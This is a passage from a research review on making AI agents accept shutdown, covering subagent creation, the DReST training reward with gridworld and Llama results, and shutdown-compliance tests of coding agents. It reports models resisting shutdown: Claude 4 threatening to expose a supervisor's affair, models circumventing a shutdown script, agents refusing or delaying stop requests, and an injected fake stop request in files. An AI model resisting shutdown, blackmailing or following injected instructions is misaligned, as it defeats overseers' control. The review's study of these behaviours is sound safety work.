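A compensated agent values this plan at 8 and Build at 9, so it won't create a helper just to outlast its shutdown. But if it has other reasons to create one, it won't give up any utility to make the helper obey shutdown commands. Soares and colleagues warn that the same problem arises when the agent acquires more hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its own code. Q-learning with overrides doesn't solve it either, since the override replaces only the agent's own actions.

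A Neutrality+ agent's choice depends on whether it values what happens after it stops. If it does, the helper yields 8 at both lengths. With equal weights, creating the helper scores 16 and Build scores 10, so the agent creates the helper even when shutdown is very unlikely. If developers train the agent to ignore everything after its own shutdown, the helper scores 0 + 8 = 8, and the agent chooses Build. But that training also makes the agent ignore the value of half-finished work.

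A neutral agent might still create helpers ("subagents") to get more done while it is running, and these could resist shutdown. Thornley cites Soares and colleagues and *Simplifying Corrigibility* (Hudson, 2024) for this worry. Hudson favours studying the simplest possible version of corrigibility, and says in the post's title that corrigible subagents are "not anti-natural".

Thornley answers that the easiest way for an AI system to create a capable helper is to copy itself. A perfect copy of a neutral agent is also neutral, so it won't give anything up to resist shutdown. Making a capable helper that isn't neutral would probably require more training, and the agent would then have to work out how to get the helper to do what the agent wants. People could also watch for this kind of training more easily than for every possible way of resisting shutdown.

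The argument about copies is weaker when the helper doesn't need to be very capable. A simple program that keeps a machine running isn't a copy of the agent and may have no shutdown command. The agent could also use a system that someone else has trained. Even if the copies are perfect, stopping the original doesn't stop them, so people have to find each copy and send it a shutdown signal.

The off-switch game gives an agent a reason to leave behind a helper that still asks for permission. In the +10 or −10 example, suppose people are retiring the agent because of a budget cut. A helper that acts at once is worth 2, while one that waits for the person's decision is worth 6. The agent therefore prefers the helper that waits, as long as the person will be there to answer.

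Causal indifference discourages disobedient helpers more directly. *Human Control* counts the system as shut down only if all its helpers have stopped too. With a penalty of *k* for failing to shut down, a helper that ignores shutdown commands scores 8 − *k* in the two-day example, while Build scores 9.

A very large penalty can make the agent waste resources. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what might keep checking that it could still shut down. If *k* were 1,000, a causally indifferent agent would accept a loss of 0.1 to run any check that reduced the risk of failure by more than 0.01 percentage points.

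An agent can also obey every shutdown command but make people afraid to give one. *Human Control* describes an agent that makes itself indispensable, so that shutting it down would do serious harm. To rule this out, Carey and Everitt require an agent to be "cautious", meaning that people can always shut it down without ending up worse off than some neutral baseline. The simple penalty *k* doesn't ensure this, because it depends only on whether the system stops. An agent could make a hospital depend on it, stop when told to, and incur no penalty for the harm to patients.

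## What have tests on trained agents shown?

Most of the verdicts so far come from formulas. Holtman's simulated agents calculated their plans instead of learning them, and Cullen and colleagues point out that many shutdown proposals are hard to implement with machine learning or hard to test on today's agents. Researchers have trained agents to be largely neutral about trajectory length, but those experiments didn't test whether agents settled for less as the risk of shutdown changed. In tests of how current language models respond when told to stop, models have treated the request as a deadline, but very rarely.

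### A reward for varying the length

Thornley and colleagues train agents to satisfy POST with a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent goes through the same small task many times. Each time, it can choose a short run or a long one, and it earns less for a length it has already chosen often. It can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between the lengths. Its best policy is to pick a length at random and do as well as possible in a run of that length.

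The tasks are gridworlds, in which an agent moves between squares and collects coins. In one of Cullen and colleagues' gridworlds, shutdown comes after two steps unless the agent moves onto a button that adds a third step. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 without pressing the button, or a coin worth 4 if it presses the button on the way.

On attempt *i*, a coin of value *c* earns a reward of

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

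Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *a* is the number of earlier runs of the same length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. If the agent had chosen every length equally often, it would have chosen each one (*i* − 1)/*k* times by now. The reward is therefore smaller for a length the agent has chosen more often than that, and larger for one it has chosen less often. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has made ten long runs in a row gets 0.59 times the usual reward for an eleventh, and 1.69 times the usual reward for a short run.

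Dividing by *m* gives the best possible result the same value at each length, so the larger coin doesn't lead the agent to favour the longer run. Thornley and colleagues prove that an agent maximising its total DReST reward chooses all lengths equally often and collects as much as it can in each.

Standard value-based methods, such as Q-learning, can't learn to choose at random like this, so the experiments use policy-gradient methods and their relatives.

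### How the trained agents scored

Both research teams give each agent two scores. The neutrality score measures how unpredictable the agent's choice of length is:

−Σ P(*l*) × log₂ P(*l*),

where P(*l*) is the probability that the agent makes a run of *l* steps. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.47, and an agent that always chooses the same length scores 0. A high score isn't the same as satisfying the condition called Neutrality. The score shows whether the agent lacks a preference between lengths it can choose outright, while Neutrality is about whether it would pay to change the odds.

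The usefulness score is

Σ P(*l*) × (average value collected in runs of length *l*) / (most that an agent could collect in runs of length *l*).

An agent that always makes the short run and takes the coin worth 2 scores 1. So does an agent that always presses the button and takes the coin worth 4.

Thornley and colleagues began with very simple agents that store separate action probabilities for each situation. In their main gridworld, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button, and the coins are worth 1, 2 and 3. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten "default" agents rewarded with the plain value of each coin. The default agents nearly always pressed the button and took the coin worth 3. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, taking the coin worth 3 when they did and the coin worth 2 when they didn't. They learned to be useful about as quickly as the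 default agents.

Each of those agents faced the same gridworld in training and testing, so the results didn't show whether the behaviour would carry over to new situations. Cullen and colleagues tested this by training neural networks with two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. They used 976 gridworlds for training and 200 others for testing, none of which was a rotated, reflected or shifted copy of a training gridworld. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written descriptions of a similar choice.

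| Agents | Usefulness, default | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality score, default | Neutrality score, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agents, same gridworld | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| PPO, new gridworlds | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A2C, new gridworlds | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, new prompts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

The agents' neutrality carried over only partly to new gridworlds. A score of 0.75 means choosing one length roughly 79% of the time and the other 21%. Because that score is an average, the agents may have nearly always chosen the same length in some gridworlds. The DReST agents were also more useful than the default agents in the new gridworlds, although the default agents had done better in training. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting the training gridworlds too closely.

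The language model scored higher, but its test was easier. The test prompts had the same form as the training prompts and differed mainly in the value of the coins, which was up to 25 in training and between 30 and 55 in the test. On 1,000 prompts, the model pressed the button and took the larger coin 436 times, and left the button alone and took the smaller coin the other 564 times, so it never chose any of the three worse options.

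A further test, less like the training, used 100 prompts in which the model could influence a human overseer. Doing so would raise its expected reward but lower its reward for each length of run, so a neutral agent would never do it. The default model did it 91 per cent of the time and the DReST model 47 per cent. That is a large reduction, but 47 per cent is also close to what choosing at random between two options would give. From this test alone, we can't tell whether the model had become unwilling to accept a lower reward in exchange for a longer run or had only learned to choose at random.

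### Would these agents hurry?

The agents in the gridworlds have information about when shutdown will come. Cullen and colleagues include the number of steps remaining in their PPO and A2C agents' observations. In a short run, taking the nearer, smaller coin is the right choice and earns the maximum usefulness score. In terms of the two-day example, the gridworlds cover only the cases where *p* is 0 or 1, and the agent chooses between them.

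Neither team tested whether agents speed up when a shutdown they can't influence becomes more likely. Thornley and colleagues planned gridworlds in which the button delays shutdown only some of the time, and Cullen and colleagues listed a direct test of Neutrality+ as future work. An unreliable button would test for resistance, by showing whether agents give up reward to change the odds of shutdown. To test for hurry, researchers could put a coin worth 4 near the agent and a more valuable one further away, allow time for only one of them, and end each run early with probability *p*. An ordinary maximiser would switch to the nearer coin as *p* rose, while a Neutrality+ agent would make the same choice at every *p* between 0 and 1.

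That choice might still be the hasty one, because of how DReST scales its rewards. In the two-day example, an agent can collect at most 4 in a one-day run and 9 in a two-day run, so DReST divides one-day yields by 4 and two-day yields by 9. Suppose the agent kept these scales when it didn't know how long it would run, and added the scaled yields for the two lengths. Build would score 1/4 + 9/9 = 1.25 and Rush would score 4/4 + 4/9 = 1.44. The agent would act as if its weight on early shutdown were 0.69, so it would rush at every *p* between 0 and 1.

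Without the division, the two lengths have equal weight and the agent builds. Developers may be able to leave the division out when the totals aren't too far apart. Thornley and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where one coin was always worth 1 and the other was worth anything from 0.01 to 100. When the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, the neutrality score stayed above 0.5, which means the agent's split between the two lengths was no more uneven than about 89 to 11. In the two-day example, the larger total is only 2.25 times the smaller.

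We don't know whether an agent would apply either scale to runs of uncertain length. Thornley's proposal also includes separate training to set the exchange rate between lengths, which neither experiment used.

### How much does neutrality cost?

Thorstad objects that the usefulness score does not reflect a large loss. In his example, there are two coins to collect, and a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button, which adds three more. A conventionally trained agent presses the button so that it has time to collect both coins. A neutral agent chooses at random between a run of two steps and a run of five.

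Suppose the short run allows one coin and the long run allows two. The neutral agent averages 1.5 coins but gets a perfect usefulness score of 1, because it collects every coin it can in whichever run it chooses. If the long run allowed 100 coins, the agent would average 50.5 and still score 1.

The agent makes the short run half the time whatever the risk of shutdown, so it isn't hurrying, although Thorstad calls the two-step plan impatient.

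Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not measure usefulness in the usual sense. If they scored agents on total coins, the highest-scoring agents would always choose the longer run, and more advanced agents with that preference might resist shutdown. Thornley and colleagues also argue that the random choice happens only in training, because outside training the agent would choose between lotteries, and it can have firm preferences between those.

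This answers the part of the objection about randomising, but not the part about what is lost when an agent refuses to give anything up for a longer run. That loss matters more in practice the more often useful work requires an agent to secure more time for itself. Cullen and colleagues planned to measure how well Neutrality+ agents do overall, without adjusting for the length of the run.

### What language models do when told to stop

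The behaviour of the language models that people now use as agents can show whether anything like hurrying before shutdown already happens, but it can't confirm or refute the designs discussed so far, because these models weren't built to any of them.

Biyani and colleagues took recordings of coding agents, cut them off partway through, added a request to stop, and observed how a model responded. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified, which has problems from real software projects; Terminal-Bench 2, which has tasks done by typing commands into a terminal; and SWE-chat, which has recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. They tested seven models with six kinds of stop request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The model could stop, ask for a delay, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the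 request came from its operator.

Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. Failing to comply meant asking for a delay, refusing or trying to carry on with the task. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.7 per cent of tests on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3 per cent in each of the three settings.

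Biyani and colleagues then had another AI model label the reason given in each non-compliant reply. The table shows the main labels as percentages of the labelled replies.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the request as a deadline | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| Request seems suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
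| No reason given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |

The deadline label covers replies in which the model speeds up because it thinks time or budget is running out. The percentages imply that there were only about 15 of these in all 63,000 tests. All of them were replies to the same request, in which the model was told that it had used 95 per cent of its token budget and must stop immediately. (Tokens are the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers often limit how many an agent may use.) Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

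This resembles hurrying, but a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour, and Biyani and colleagues say their labels don't establish motives. The labels may also miss some hurrying, because each reply gets only one label and a model that sped up without explaining itself would count as giving no reason.

Some replies labelled "nearly finished" also come close to hurrying, because the model tries to secure a result before it stops. In one, Kimi K3 checked that a scheduled shutdown was genuine and then asked for a delay because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. But a model that only tries to submit finished work is delaying shutdown rather than settling for a smaller gain.

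Models complied most often when told in the request that the task had been cancelled and their changes wouldn't be used. We would expect this if the models were trying to secure results, because an agent has no reason to secure gains that shutdown will undo. But the six requests differed in several other ways, including who seemed to be sending them, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The tests also couldn't show how a model behaves when it has notice of a shutdown, because the models were told without warning to stop immediately, and the researchers blocked any further work on the task. A model that complies with such a request might still cut corners if it knew hours in advance that it would be shut down. Models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Two other AI models, acting as judges, rated the SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench transcripts as very likely to be evaluations,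 and were less sure about those from SWE-chat.

### Tests that announce a shutdown

Thorstad discusses two experiments in which models had notice of a shutdown. In one, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In the other, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown and went on to later problems 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

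These experiments tested for resistance and didn't score the models' pace. The maths test also gave models little opportunity to hurry. Shutdown came when a model asked for another problem, so working faster on the current one wouldn't have let it solve any more problems.

Unclear instructions may explain part of the resistance. Thorstad cites a Google DeepMind team's finding that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown in the maths test once the instructions explained how to let it happen. They also stopped when they were given the reason for the shutdown.

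Some models may likewise treat a budget warning as a deadline because they aren't sure that it is an order. Agents get budget warnings in normal work, where the warnings usually do mean that the agent should finish soon. When Biyani and colleagues repeated their tests without a named operator or a signature to check, the token-budget request had the highest non-compliance of the six requests, at 20.6 per cent on SWE-bench and 31.1 per cent on Terminal-Bench. The rates were 1.5 and 4.4 per cent in the main tests, where models could confirm that the request was genuine. Fable 5's rate on Terminal-Bench was 70 per cent without the check and zero with it.

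Most of the additional non-compliant replies continued the task, and the reason labels come from the main tests, so we can't tell how many of these models were rushing to finish. Some caution about unverified requests is also reasonable. When the researchers hid a fake stop request in the files and query results that an agent reads during its task, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed it in 26 of 32 cases.
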